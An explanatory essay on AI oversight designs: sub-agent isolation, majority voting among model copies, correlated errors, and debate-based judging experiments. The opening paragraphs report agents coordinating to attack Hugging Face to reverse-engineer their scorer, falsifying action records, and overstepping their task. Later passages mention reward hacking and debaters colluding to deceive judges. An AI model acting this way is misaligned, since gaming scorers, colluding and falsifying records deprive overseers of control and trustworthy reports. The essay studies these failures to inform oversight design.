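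METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, traced this to a problem shared by many of the agents, which had been given unintentionally impossible tasks. They began looking for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. Within hours they could produce the required answer to any task, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had found it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and much less to steal answers.

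The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Because the results would help the group, some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own task. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, though it was hard to tell how much the coordination helped overall.

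When the attack began, 533 agents had been using the message board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined in. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. METR found that they joined because they expected the research into cheating to be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could redact non-public information. The roughly 1,300 transcripts contained far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. The investigators also couldn't query the main model involved. These limits make the finer percentages uncertain but cast little doubt on the main finding, because the investigators had a copy of the actual messages.

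The incident is weak evidence about whether meta-execution would hold. The ExploitGym agents had powerful tools, ran for days and shared infrastructure. A sub-agent that receives one short message, returns a number and then stops has far fewer opportunities to find another agent. The incident also did not involve a failed restriction on the size or type of messages, because the agents communicated through a route that nobody had intended as a channel.

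The calculation that three runs of Twin Agent would fail only 0.6% of the time depends on the runs being independent, as do most arguments for checking one copy of a model against another. If the copies can coordinate, a vote among them may be no safer than a single copy. Designers therefore can't assume that separate copies are independent just because they didn't give them a way to communicate.

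Nobody had attacked these agents with a malicious input, either. They had a common aim because they all had to satisfy the same kind of scorer to succeed, and communication helped them do so. A tree of sub-agents might similarly acquire a common aim if training rewarded every copy for how highly people rated the final answer. Hiding the parent's question would make it harder for a copy to know what would raise that rating, but wouldn't remove the incentive to raise it.

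It may also be hard to tell afterwards whether isolation held. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's data showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own actions to fool the scorer, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out that it had missed less obvious ones.

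## How isolation keeps one agent's errors from spreading

An agent can make a mistake without an attacker or a conspiracy. The copy studying the pump might misread 14,000 as 24,000 in one run out of a thousand. Its parent would then use the wrong figure, and the village would buy a pump that can't supply it. If the copy also writes the figure in a transcript that its siblings read, they may base their own answers on it. Isolation prevents the error from reaching the siblings directly, but it can't protect the parent, which has to read its children's answers. Something else has to catch the error before the parent uses it.

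Without such a check, amplification makes a system less reliable, because a tree makes many calls and one failure can spoil the result. If ten agents contribute to a decision and each fails 1% of the time, the decision goes wrong in about 10% of cases.

### Three copies and a vote

Christiano proposed reliability amplification in October 2016 to deal with random failures. He models an unreliable agent as one that acts as an adversary with a small probability e and behaves well otherwise. The procedure draws three such agents. They talk for a while, each proposes an action, and each then approves any of the three proposals it finds acceptable. The group takes the action with the most approvals, breaking ties at random. This vote doesn't help against an attack that corrupts every copy of the agent.

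Two or more of the three agents are adversaries about 3e² of the time, and the group then probably fails. Exactly one is an adversary much more often, about 3e of the time. If the other two can't tell its proposal from a good one, the group in effect picks one of the three proposals at random. It then fails about 3e × 1/3 = e of the time, which is no better than a single agent. The benefit therefore depends on whether well-behaved agents can recognise good proposals. If they reduce the chance of picking the bad proposal from one in three to one in six, the failure rate falls to about e/2, and repeating the procedure can reduce it further. If they always recognise the bad proposal, only the roughly 3e² risk from having two or more adversaries remains.

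Engineers have long protected computers from faults by running a calculation three times and taking the majority result. This works because the calculation has one correct result, so all the runs without faults agree. Christiano's agents may face a question with many good answers. In his example, there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks one of the 100 at random. If the agents with good answers can't agree, there may be no way to tell which answer is bad, in which case the failure rate stays at 1%. "How should the district spend its water budget?" has many good answers, while "Is 7,450 lower than 6,980?" has only one. Splitting a question into small ones that each have one correct answer therefore makes voting easier.

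A series of decisions is even harder. Suppose one agent proposes opening talks with a supplier because it has a negotiating plan in mind, and the group votes for its proposal. If that agent fails the next day, the other two don't know how to continue. Christiano answers that the agents have to work out a joint plan that the others can continue if one fails.

He also assumed that the three agents have roughly equal abilities, since an adversary much smarter than the other two could win the discussion. And agents that spend time criticising each other's proposals have less time to think about their own.

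Reliability amplification therefore reduces ability somewhat, while ordinary amplification reduces reliability. Christiano hoped that alternating the two would improve both. If amplification multiplies the failure rate by ten and voting then turns a rate of e into 3e², a rate of 1 in 10,000 rises to 1 in 1,000 and then falls to 3 in a million. But a rate of 1% rises to 10% and falls only to 3%, which leaves the system less reliable than when it started. The scheme needs agents that are already fairly reliable, or a vote that reduces failures more than this one does. Christiano called success "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing".

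One reader of the proposal asked where random failures would come from. Voting does harm if a particular input makes an agent fail nearly every time, and it is unnecessary if the inputs are so small that the agent always behaves well. Today's language models can fail at random because they usually choose each word partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next.

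### Talking before the vote

The case for voting goes back to Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, states it for a choice between two options. If every voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters decide independently, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the number of voters grows.

Discussion undermines that independence. Suppose one of three copies misreads the brochure and starts by saying that the pump lifts 24,000 litres a day. The other two may check the table, or they may trust the figure and approve a proposal based on it. But if the three never talk, they can't point out each other's mistakes, and they may never agree on an answer to an open question.

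For closed questions, a designer can avoid most of this conflict by having the copies answer separately and letting them talk only if they disagree. This keeps them from influencing each other's first answers. It doesn't help if all three make the same mistake, because they then agree and never talk.

### What shared failures cost

Suppose a task takes 1,000 model calls, each call fails with probability e = 10^−6, and one failed call spoils the task. If three independent copies make each call, a majority of them fails on a given call with probability 3e² − 2e³, or about 3 × 10^−12. Now suppose the copies are not fully independent, and 1% of a copy's failures have a cause that makes the other two fail on the same call.

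| Arrangement | Failure rate per call | Failure rate for the task |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, no voting | 10^−6 | About 10^−3 |
| Three copies vote once, on the finished task | 10^−6 | About 3 × 10^−6 |
| Three copies vote on every call | 3 × 10^−12 | About 3 × 10^−9 |
| Three copies vote on every call, 1% of failures shared | 10^−8 | About 10^−5 |

Voting on every call is a thousand times as reliable as voting once at the end. This is a good reason to split a task into isolated pieces, because each vote then removes an error before another agent can use it.

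The failure rate in the last row is over 3,000 times the rate in the row above, even though 99% of the failures are still independent. Adding voters barely lowers it, because voting removes independent failures but not shared ones. With five copies, independent failures would spoil only about one task in 10^14, but shared ones would still spoil one in 100,000. Three copies of one model share their weights and training, and often nearly the same prompt, which could make them fail together.

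### How often models make the same mistake

Most measurements of shared errors compare different models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second dataset of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs of models from the same company shared more errors, as did pairs of more accurate models. One of the highest agreement rates was 97%, between two closely related Llama models from Meta.

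In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that the mistakes of 130 models overlapped more as the models became more accurate. They measured how much more often two models agree than two independent models of the same accuracy would. To avoid comparing related models, they compared each model only with models of similar ability from other developers.

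They also asked nine models to judge other models' answers without an answer key, which is close to what agents do in approval voting. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 marked 71% of a smaller Qwen2.5 model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the smaller Qwen2.5 model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. If a judge tends to approve mistakes it would make itself, a copy of the model that wrote an answer is a poor choice to judge it.

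Two papers from 2026 also report that different models make correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) puts the average correlation between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini at 0.77 across forecasts of 568 events, and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among them got 84.3% right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Part of the gap may come from weaker models outvoting the best one, which can't happen among copies of a single model.

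According to *Odds Law* (2026), if the votes of n committee members have a correlation of r, their vote share varies as much as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent voters. For 1,000 members and a correlation of 0.1, that is about ten. The same formula applies to averages, so three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, compared with 1.9 to 2.5 for three forecasters whose correlation is in the human range.

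*Odds Law* also proves, however, that correlation by itself only slows the gain in accuracy from adding voters, provided that each member remains more likely to be right than wrong whatever they have in common. When the shared cause makes most members wrong, adding votes cannot push the error rate below a certain floor. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves this for repeated answers from one model. With enough votes, the group settles on the answer the model gives most often, so if that answer is wrong, the chance of a correct result falls to zero.

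Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with 99% accuracy, except for one difficult question in a hundred, where its accuracy is only 40%. A single copy gets 1.59% of questions wrong. A majority vote of three copies lowers that to 0.68%. With 1,000 copies, the error rate rises to 1%, because the majority gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the difficult ones wrong.

If one kind of mistake is worse than the other, a simple majority may also be the wrong rule. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a model of shared errors to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks and uses it to choose how many votes to require. A council that would lose far more by buying a useless pump than by rejecting a good one might require all three copies to vote yes. One wrong yes is then less likely to decide the purchase,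 but three copies that misread the same table will still be unanimous.

### A model that reads its own mistakes

Voting removes errors after agents have made them, but isolation may also make errors less likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model makes more mistakes when its context already contains some of its own earlier ones.

Their task needs no planning and almost no knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models they tried got the first turn right, but by turn 15 even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B answering without reasoning first, had made an error in more than half of its runs.

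A fixed error rate would explain some of this, since the chance of having made a mistake grows with each step. At 99% accuracy per step, a model has a 50% chance of getting through 69 steps without a mistake, and at 99.9% it has the same chance of getting through 693. But the accuracy of individual turns also fell as the task went on. The length of the conversation and the mistakes in it were both possible causes. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

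Both causes mattered. When the history contained no errors, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while models with over 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. As the share of wrong answers in the history rose, accuracy fell for large models too. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn in training to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which is another mistake when the text is full of them.

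Reasoning models did better. Qwen3 models trained to think before answering were as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer to earlier answers. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step, or to check its earlier work, wasn't enough to get the same result. The result for reasoning models comes from one family of models and one artificial task, but it weakens this argument for isolation, because a model that ignores its earlier mistakes gains less from not seeing them.

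Removing old turns from the context helped the other models. Gemma3-12B lasted longer the fewer recent turns its context included. Voting over several answers from the same model added little. One likely reason is that all the answers followed the same history, so any mistakes in it affected every vote.

Removing old turns works here because the model needs only the latest total to continue. But neither a short history nor a reasoning model corrects a total that is already wrong. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. If the total should be 140 but an earlier turn left it at 150, a model that adds 20 and answers 170 is counted as correct for that turn, although the right total is 160.

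*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan et al., 2023) compared models that reasoned in one continuous text with models that answered subquestions in separate contexts and then combined the answers. It tested whether the reasoning a model writes down determines its answer, a property called faithfulness. One test inserted a mistake into the reasoning to see if the final answer changed. Using separate contexts made the reasoning more faithful but the answers somewhat less accurate.

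If the final answer really depends on "24,000 litres", an overseer tracing a bad recommendation to its source can find the error by checking that figure. But the test counts it as a success when an inserted mistake changes the final answer, so a wrong sub-answer does more damage in a more faithful system. A model that reads the whole brochure might arrive at the right recommendation despite a mistake in its notes, but a parent that sees only its children's answers needs those answers checked before it receives them.

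### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, combined isolation with a vote on every step. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, models that wrote out the whole solution by themselves began to fail at six or seven disks, which take about a hundred moves.

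Each call handled one move. The prompt contained the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but none of the other million moves. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which went to the next call. In tests on samples of moves, the error rate per call stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew, as it should if each call receives only what it needs.

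For every move, the system kept asking the same small model, GPT-4.1-mini, until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If p is the chance of a correct answer and there is one competing wrong answer, the correct one wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Suppose p is 99.9%. If an answer needs a lead of only one vote to win, the first answer always wins, and the system would make about a thousand errors. Requiring a lead of two gives it a 35% chance of finishing without an error, and requiring a lead of three raises that chance to 99.9%. In the actual run, the system solved the puzzle without an error.

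The vote depends on splitting the task into small steps. If each call had to produce 10,000 moves, only about one answer in 22,000 would be entirely correct at that error rate, and the system would need about 66,000 attempts on average to get three correct answers. Meyerson and colleagues show that the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

Their results also provide some evidence about whether copies of one model make the same errors. In two runs on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, no move went wrong in both. This rules out heavy sharing of errors but not a small amount. If each run contained about ten errors, and each error had a 10% chance of recurring in the other run, there would still be a 35% chance of seeing no overlap.

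The full run was a better test, and it revealed shared errors. If errors were independent, Meyerson and colleagues expected the first two votes to both be wrong on at most one or two moves. They found more such moves, and many more when they accepted very long answers or repaired badly formatted ones. Above about 700 tokens, the error rate rose from around one in a thousand to about one in ten. The system therefore discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format and asked again. This barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which both votes were wrong.

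One move needed 18 votes. Disk 2 was at the top of a peg, but several copies mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk. They all chose the same illegal move, which put disk 13 on top of the smaller disk 2. But they wrote down the new position in two different ways, so their votes were split between two wrong answers. The correct answer eventually won, and its lead kept growing when the researchers drew more samples. The researchers could not explain why a few moves like this were so much harder than the rest. They suggest rewording the prompt between votes, so that copies don't all make errors caused by the same wording.

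The Towers of Hanoi suits this method about as well as any task could. Meyerson and colleagues provided the strategy, so no agent had to work out how to split the problem. Every move had a single correct answer, and two answers counted as the same only if they matched exactly. The researchers describe the experiment as a test of how well models follow a plan, and leave open whether important problems can always be split this way.

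In a preliminary follow-up, the model also did the splitting. One group of agents proposed ways to divide a multiplication into two simpler problems, another voted on the proposals, and further agents solved the parts and combined the results. With enough votes, the system correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers and 95% of the pairs of six-digit numbers. However, a multiplication has a single correct answer, and every good way of splitting it leads to that answer.

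The council's questions are harder to put to a vote. Three copies asked whether the village can get spare parts might answer "yes, within a week", "yes, from the dealer in town" and "probably". Someone has to decide which of these agree before counting the votes. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a model for that, which adds another call that can fail. And if the brochure prints the figure for a 30-metre well in large type and the one for 60 metres in a footnote, every copy may make the same mistake and report 24,000 litres, which voting would not catch.

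## What a debate judge is not shown

Debate may catch a mistake that a vote would miss, because one copy of the model can win by finding an overlooked footnote and showing it to the judge. The judge only has to check the part the debaters dispute, so she can decide a large question after seeing very little of it.

### One path through a million facts

Suppose a water company has a million meters. One debater, Alice, claims that they recorded 310 million litres yesterday, and the other, Bob, disputes it. Alice must then state a total for each of the company's ten regions. The judge checks that the ten numbers add up to 310 million, and Bob picks one that he says is wrong. Alice splits that region into ten districts, Bob picks a district, and they continue until only one meter remains. Each round cuts the number of disputed meters to a tenth, so this takes six rounds.

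The judge then reads that meter. She has done six additions and looked at one reading out of a million, but if both debaters play well, she knows whether the total was right. If it was wrong, at least one of Alice's numbers must be wrong in every round for them to add up, so Bob can follow the error down to a meter whose reading she misstated. If the total was right and Alice keeps telling the truth, her last number will match the meter whichever path Bob takes.

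Amplification would have to go through all the readings. With ten subqueries per agent, that takes 1,111,111 agents.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses the same method to count the prime numbers up to some limit, halving the range in each round. In a non-mathematical example from the paper, two debaters are asked where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches in Bali or the weather in Alaska. If Alice had answered "Bali" with "Wait, no... Hawaii!", she would have lost, because a debater who switches arguments admits defeat. Without this rule, a debater could answer every refutation with a new claim, and the debate would have to cover the whole tree.

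Irving and colleagues also describe what debate could do in theory. A judge who can do only quick calculations can settle problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify, by checking a single agent's answer. She can settle any problem in PSPACE by judging a debate between perfect players. PSPACE is probably much larger than NP and contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since no real debater plays perfectly.

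### The debater has to find the flaw

The scheme depends on the claim in "AI safety via debate" that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the meter example, Bob has to know which of the ten numbers is wrong in each of the six rounds. If only one meter is wrong and Bob guesses, he reaches it one time in a million, no more often than a judge who picks a meter at random. If he chooses correctly 95% of the time in each round, he reaches it in 74% of debates, and at 99% he reaches it in 94%.

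Knowing where the flaw is may not be enough, because Bob also has to show it to the judge. The meter settles the dispute only if Alice can't fake the reading. Irving and colleagues generalize this condition, requiring that whatever the debaters reveal be genuine. In some debates, a debater may also be sure that a long argument is wrong without being able to point to the faulty step.

The meters are also an easy case because their readings can be added together, whereas a judge deciding whether a pump is a good purchase has to weigh different considerations against each other. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary, but they aren't sure that this gives the right answer when the parts combine in complicated ways.

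### A dispute about one pixel

Irving and colleagues built a website where people play a debate game. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge cannot see. The debaters can say whatever they like and draw rectangles on a blank copy of the image. Each may reveal one pixel per game.

Suppose the photograph shows a cat. Alice says it's a cat, marks a small rectangle, and says the cat's green eye is at its centre. Bob has to claim that it's a dog, so he says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob needs another lie to answer this, and the argument continues until they disagree about a particular pixel. Alice then reveals that pixel and wins.

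One pixel each is enough because the threat of revealing it deters most false claims. If Alice says a pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win at once. If he doesn't reveal it, he has in effect admitted that she is right.

Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found lying extremely difficult once the players knew how to play. They left formal tests to later work. Christiano played three rounds of a similar game and thought the honest debater could win quite easily. He took this as a sign that amplification could also classify images, by following the same claims in the opposite direction, from pixels up to "cat".

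### Recognising a digit from six pixels

The formal experiment in the 2018 paper used neural networks and search programs instead of people. Its images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues trained the judge, a neural network, to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen non-black pixels, or from four in a second version.

In the debate, an honest player named the correct digit and a liar named another. They took turns revealing pixels, three each in the six-pixel version, and the judge chose the digit that better fitted those pixels. The players could not fake a pixel, but the liar could pick the most misleading ones. Before each move, a player's program tested 10,000 continuations on the judge, so the players could predict well what would convince it.

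| Pixels the judge saw | Accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar not committed to one digit | Debate, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

An image counted as a success in the last column only if the honest player could beat all nine possible lies. The comparison is fair because a judge looking at random pixels also has to prefer the correct digit to the other nine.

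Much of the gain came from making the liar commit to an answer. A liar who has said "6" has to defend it to the end, so the honest player can choose pixels that count against a 6. In a sample game that OpenAI published, the liar tried to pass off a 5 as a 6 by revealing pixels along the digit's lower curve, but the judge still recognised the 5.

The lies that succeeded mostly involved 8s and 9s. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues thought this was probably because the players could reveal only pixels that weren't black. To prove that a digit isn't an 8, the honest player would have to show black where an 8 has a stroke, which the rules didn't allow. A limit on what the judge can see may therefore hide the evidence that would refute a lie.

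Later image tests were less encouraging. In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, debate between fully capable agents was 4.8% to 22.9% more accurate than consultancy, in which a single agent argues for one answer. But debate never beat randomly chosen pixels by more than 2.9%. The proposed explanation is that random pixels were already informative and that the judge, trained only on random pixels, didn't account for agents choosing pixels to mislead it.

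### Judges who could not read the story

In 2018 few systems reasoned better than a human judge, so Irving and colleagues proposed giving the debaters information that the judge can't see. In their words, this replaces "thinks better" with "knows more". The hidden image gives the debaters this advantage, and later researchers used hidden texts in the same way.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) held debates on hard two-answer questions about science-fiction stories of about 6,300 tokens. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, had read the story. The human judges saw only the arguments and short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine. By the end of an average debate, they had seen 3.5% of the story. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argued for one answer,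 which was wrong half the time.

Earlier debates on questions from the same dataset had not made judges more accurate. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael and colleagues attributed their different result to longer debates, judges who could ask questions, and a wider information gap between debaters and judges, since their judges couldn't read the story at all.

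In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran the test with language models as debaters and both people and models as judges. They also measured how well judges did with only the question and the two answers.

| Debaters and judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judged by people (Michael and colleagues) | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
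| GPT-4 judged by people (Michael and colleagues) | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo judged by people (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo judged by language models (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Consultancy did well with GPT-4 partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of their mistakes in human consultancies, judges had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, whereas in a debate the opponent can supply that evidence.

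*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to nine tasks. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 made the arguments, and the judges were four language models, three of them weaker than Gemini Pro 1.5. On the three tasks where the article was hidden from the judge, every judge except the weakest was more accurate with debate than with consultancy or no help. But all four judges were most accurate when they read the article themselves.

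This last result shows how much hiding the text affects the comparison. A judge without help must answer questions about a story she has never seen, while one who watches a debate at least reads quotations from it. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) calls the unaided judge a weak baseline because she has less information. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) makes the broader criticism that most of the positive results for debate come from experiments that artificially hide the text from the judge.

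### When the judge can see everything

A judge who reasons less well than the debaters can read the whole problem and still not know the answer. Kenton and colleagues tested this with questions on mathematics, logic and science, where no article was hidden from the judge. Debate still beat consultancy, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. Compared with having the judge answer alone, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and lowered accuracy when the judge was the same model as the debaters.

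*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used newer models and a stronger comparison. One model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution. In the debate version, another copy of the same model acted as a critic and agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and all the arguments, then decided whether the solution was right. The gains below are in macro-F1 points, on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

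| Debater and judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (logic) | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

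The judges that benefited accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, so training on their verdicts would reward fewer mistakes.

Elasky and colleagues found that pairs succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims against the problem. A wide gap in problem-solving wasn't enough, as the last row shows. The judges that gained nothing tended to summarise the critic's objection as if it were testimony. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs of models.

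They also found that the debate worked just as well without rebuttals, because nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Kenton and colleagues also saw no significant effect from cutting three rounds to one. But the one-path argument depends on several rounds that each narrow the dispute. Khan and colleagues note that their judges read entire transcripts, whereas in the original proposal a judge settles only one small part. So these results support showing a judge an opponent's objection, but they hardly test whether six rounds can reduce a million facts to one.

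Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human judges whose existing beliefs might interfere with their judgment. The experiment did not hide a text from the judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological topics, and about half the judges started out with a mistaken belief about the general topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but random guessing would score 50%. When groups of judges cast weighted votes after a debate, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

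Results varied among language model judges. When the researchers supplied no belief, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance.

All of these experiments used models already trained for other purposes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) instead used debate to train models. According to Carro and colleagues, it gave the first evidence that this reduces reward hacking (earning high ratings without doing the task properly) compared with ordinary training on another model's ratings. Each debater first reasons in private, where neither the judge nor the opponent can see. Irving and colleagues had suggested letting each debater see the other's internal activations, which would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

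### Hiding a text to protect the judge

In the story experiments, researchers hid the text to put the judge at a disadvantage. The stories were harmless, and reading them would have made her more accurate. In a real scheme, a designer might hide most of a text because the judge has no time to read it, or because it could manipulate her.

Irving and colleagues describe ways to protect a debate judge by limiting what the judge reads. If one debater, Bob, answers a question with a hundred-page plan that would have bad consequences, his opponent Alice can warn the judge and reveal only the passages she needs, so most of the plan stays hidden. They also thought that a single short sentence was unlikely to take control of a person's mind. If debaters may write only short statements, an attack would need several, and the opponent could point it out before it was complete. A designer could also show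 the judge only three statements of a long debate at a time. In theory this is still enough to judge the debate, but Irving and colleagues expected people to judge less well that way.

The story experiments suggest how much such limits reduce judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues estimated that a perfect judge would score about 92.5% on their questions, because some were flawed. Judges who saw a few per cent of the story reached 84%. Khan and colleagues' language-model judges scored 92.5% with the full text and 76% after a debate. These losses are moderate, but the judges knew which quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues expected that without this check, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right.

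The experiments don't show that the limits protect the judge, because none of the texts contained an attack on her. Hiding most of a brochure also protects her less than it seems to, since the debaters choose what she reads. If the brochure contains one manipulative sentence, the debater arguing for the pump can quote it. Michael and colleagues allowed quotations of up to 250 characters per turn. At about one bit per letter, that is roughly 200 bits, twice the amount at which Christiano no longer felt safe. Bob can object to the quotation only after the judge has read it.

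Debaters may also get better at this with training. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which debaters trained against a weaker judge became more accurate in mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's errors. The opponent's warning is no help if both debaters want the same thing. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) raises the possibility that advanced debaters will work together to deceive the judge.

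Even a debate that ends with the right verdict can influence the judge in ways nobody intended. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a protocol can ensure accurate statements and a correct verdict without controlling what else the transcript conveys. For example, Alice might win an argument about the pump with a true quotation that also makes the judge trust the manufacturer next time.

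Protective limits on what a judge sees may do more harm when the debaters' advantage over the judge is in reasoning. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the judges who benefited could see the whole problem and checked the critic's objections against it. If a designer hid most of a program from them, they could check an objection only if the debate had narrowed it to the lines they were allowed to read. Rebuttals would have to do this narrowing, but they made no measurable difference in those experiments, so there is little evidence yet that debaters can make up for what such a judge isn't shown.

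## Why copies of a debater are questioned separately

If a debate narrows to one small claim, that claim has to mean the same thing at the end as it did at the start. In late 2019, a team at OpenAI held debates on physics puzzles between people, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one, and found that dishonest debaters could often evade this requirement. The team wanted judges without expertise to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) reports that free-form debates missed this target even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions or pretended not to understand them.

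The team then made the debaters narrow the dispute to a single claim, round by round. But each argument was limited to 250 characters, so the debaters couldn't define every term precisely. A dishonest debater could therefore wait to see which claim was attacked before deciding what a word had meant.

### One word with two meanings

Suppose Alice argues for buying the village pump. She claims that the pump's output is 24,000 litres a day and that this output covers the village's need of 20,000 litres. The brochure gives 24,000 litres for a well 30 metres deep and 14,000 litres for one as deep as the village's.

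Without a further rule, Bob has to pick one claim to challenge. If he objects that the pump won't deliver 24,000 litres, Alice replies that by "output" she meant the manufacturer's figure for a 30-metre well, and shows the judge the table. If he objects that the village would run short, she replies that "output" meant water from the village's own well, and 24,000 is more than 20,000. Neither meaning makes both claims true, but Alice wins either way because the judge rules only on the claim Bob challenged.

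Cross-examination lets Bob question a copy of Alice, saved just after she wrote the two claims. He asks, "Does 'output' mean water from a 30-metre well or from the village's well?" The copy doesn't know which claim he will challenge. If it answers "a 30-metre well", he challenges the second claim. If it answers "the village's well", he challenges the first and shows the judge the row for 60 metres. He can also show the judge if the copy refuses to answer, or if it contradicts itself when he asks several times.

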